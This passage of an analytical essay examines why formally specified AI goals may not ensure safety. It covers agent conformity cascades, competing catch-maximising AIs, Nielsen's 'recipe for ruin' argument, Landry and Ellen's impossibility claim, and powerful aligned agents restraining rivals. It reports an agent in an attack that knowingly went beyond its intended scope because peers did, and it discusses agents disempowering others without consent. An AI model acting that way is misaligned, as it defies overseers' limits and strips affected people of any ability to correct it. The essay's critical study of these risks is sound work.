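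Another of these studies, by De Marzo and colleagues, suggests how this can happen. They count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position, and find that conformity can push a whole population towards the opposite one. Suppose each of 1,000 agents, asked alone, would refuse an improper request nine times in ten. About 100 would agree, with practically no chance of a majority. Now suppose they answer in turn, see all the earlier answers, and copy whichever answer is ahead by two or more. There is then about a 1.2% chance that agreement gets two ahead first and almost every agent agrees. The first few answers decide the outcome, and Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interact could substantially alter a group's decision.

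Something similar seems to have happened in the Hugging Face attack. Großmann quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

These results support a weaker claim than Großmann's. As Großmann acknowledges, none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, and the studies define alignment differently. An agent that pursued the right formula would also take into account how its choices affected the group. If every agent had the same formula and they could coordinate, much of the problem might disappear.

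The problem would remain if the agents served different people. Suppose two fishing companies share a lake, and each has an AI that maximises its catch. If both fish moderately, each company gets 50 tonnes a year. If only one overfishes, it gets 70 and the other gets 20, and if both do, each gets 30. Each AI gets a larger catch by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both companies end up with 30 tonnes. The AIs' goals match their owners' wishes exactly, but both owners would be better off if the AIs could make a binding agreement to fish moderately.

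### Power in obedient hands

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that obedient systems could be as dangerous as rebellious ones because of the power that artificial superintelligence would give to whoever used it. Knowledge deep enough to be very useful tends to be dangerous too. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons.

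Nielsen asks whether some cheap and simple technology could kill most or all of humanity. He calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", and his version of Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis is that one may exist. A superintelligence could find such a recipe much sooner than people would, and reduce the expertise needed to use it. Some people might want to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.

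A well-aligned AI would refuse to help such a group, but this protects people only if the group can't get another AI. Nielsen expects armed forces, open-source developers and others to draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. He also cites research in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more willing to give dangerous help. He therefore considers safety a property of a system in a particular environment. Alignment research could also make matters worse, because it makes AI more attractive to customers. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race to build more powerful systems.

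Nielsen admits that nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, and that he and an acquaintance he greatly respects have opposite intuitions about it. Institutions have also adapted to huge increases in destructive power before. His argument shows that alignment might not be enough, but it can't show how likely a disaster is.

A formal goal differs somewhat from the obedience Nielsen has in mind. QACI's machine would follow one user's considered judgement rather than every customer's request, so a cult member couldn't simply ask it for a weapon. But the formula works for whichever user it locates, so if Orthogonal published a method for building such a machine, the cult could build one with its own member as the user.

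### The claim that long-term safety is impossible

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go further and argue that no artificial general intelligence could remain safe indefinitely, whatever goal it started with. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system learns about the world, maintains and modifies itself, and is part of the world it acts on.
2. Most complex processes have no shortcut that would let a system predict their results faster than they happen, so it can't foresee all the effects of its own parts on their surroundings.
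3. It therefore can't permanently prevent changes to its code and hardware, and the changes that help the hardware survive and spread will become more common.
4. Artificial hardware thrives in conditions very different from those that people need.
5. Over time, the system will remake its surroundings to suit its hardware, and people will die out.

They expect this to happen within about 500 years of such a system's arrival. They think the original goal makes no lasting difference, because a system that spends effort on protecting people will eventually lose out to variants that don't.

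The second premise is too weak to support the argument. To defend it, Landry claimed that most algorithms are already in their simplest form. One reader objected that anyone can add a useless line to a program without changing what it does, so every program has many versions that are not the simplest. More fundamentally, controlling something rarely requires predicting all of it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without calculating the path of any molecule. The argument depends on no one being able to detect and correct the harmful changes, which does not follow from unpredictability in general.

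The premise about selection also depends on how often changes escape repair. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goal and restores any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two fail together is about three in a trillion. Landry and Ellen could reply that the copies share an environment and might fail for the same reason, and that any constant risk eventually leads to failure. But failure after a billion years would be very different from failure after 500. A system with a 0.002% chance of irreparable corruption each year would have about a 1% chance of failing within five centuries. The premises don't determine the real rate, so they can't support the figure of 500 years.

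Readers also criticised the definition of safety. Landry and Ellen call a system aligned if its continued existence never leads to conditions outside the range in which people can survive. One reader replied that an AI that made the Earth uninhabitable after a trillion years might still have been a good outcome, and that another AI could do terrible harm in a year and then stop existing. Ellen agreed with both points but maintained that extinction would come far sooner. Another reader pointed out that the definition is not connected to mathematical objects, so nobody could yet use it in a formal proof of impossibility.

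The argument is more useful as a warning than as a proof. It identifies a pressure on any system that copies and rebuilds itself among competitors. A goal would have to withstand that pressure for as long as the system existed.

### Leaving the problem to the agent

Supporters of formal goals reply to most of these objections by arguing that a sufficiently capable aligned agent would deal with the problems itself. If the formula gives high scores to futures in which people flourish and keep control of their values, an agent pursuing it has a reason to notice when those values change. It also has a reason to look for its own rare failures, make agreements with other AIs, and stop anyone from using a recipe for ruin. The people who write the formula therefore wouldn't need to foresee these problems.

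This reply is strongest if one AI becomes far more powerful than any other, which Leake treats as the most likely scenario. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to Nielsen, arguing that if the world is heading for a single dominant AI, the goal is to align it. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe, and that alignment work may have brought such an AI closer while making it less likely that only one will dominate. He added that unless one organisation with an aligned superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own, and some of them will want different things.

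The agent would therefore need enough power to restrain everyone else, and would need it before a dangerous rival appeared. Great intelligence may not be enough, because destruction can be much easier than defence. Nielsen's example is fire, which anyone can start for nothing. According to one estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. If some future weapon were much harder to defend against than fire, the agent would have to stop people from making it, which could mean watching laboratories and computers all over the world.

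Eckersley gives a reason to distrust any agent in that position. His "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and contain no uncertainty will try to disable or disempower other agents in almost all cases. He suggests that agents with uncertain objectives would be more tolerant, much as people who doubt their own ideology tend to be. He has not proved either claim. He makes an exception for objectives tuned finely enough to include preserving other agents, though he doubts that anyone could define one. A good formal goal would have to be such an objective, so the conjecture suggests that defining one is hard but doesn't show that it is impossible.

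Having power also doesn't give an agent the right to use it. People who never agreed to the formula would live under an agent they couldn't vote out or correct, even if it predicted their wishes accurately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that many AI systems should serve different purposes, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. That would be easier to justify to those people, but it would leave the rivals in place. QACI's user could try to combine the two approaches by giving low scores to any action that restrained others without their consent, but the agent might then be too slow to stop a dangerous rival. Without that penalty, one person's answer in a hypothetical week could decide who else was allowed to build AI.
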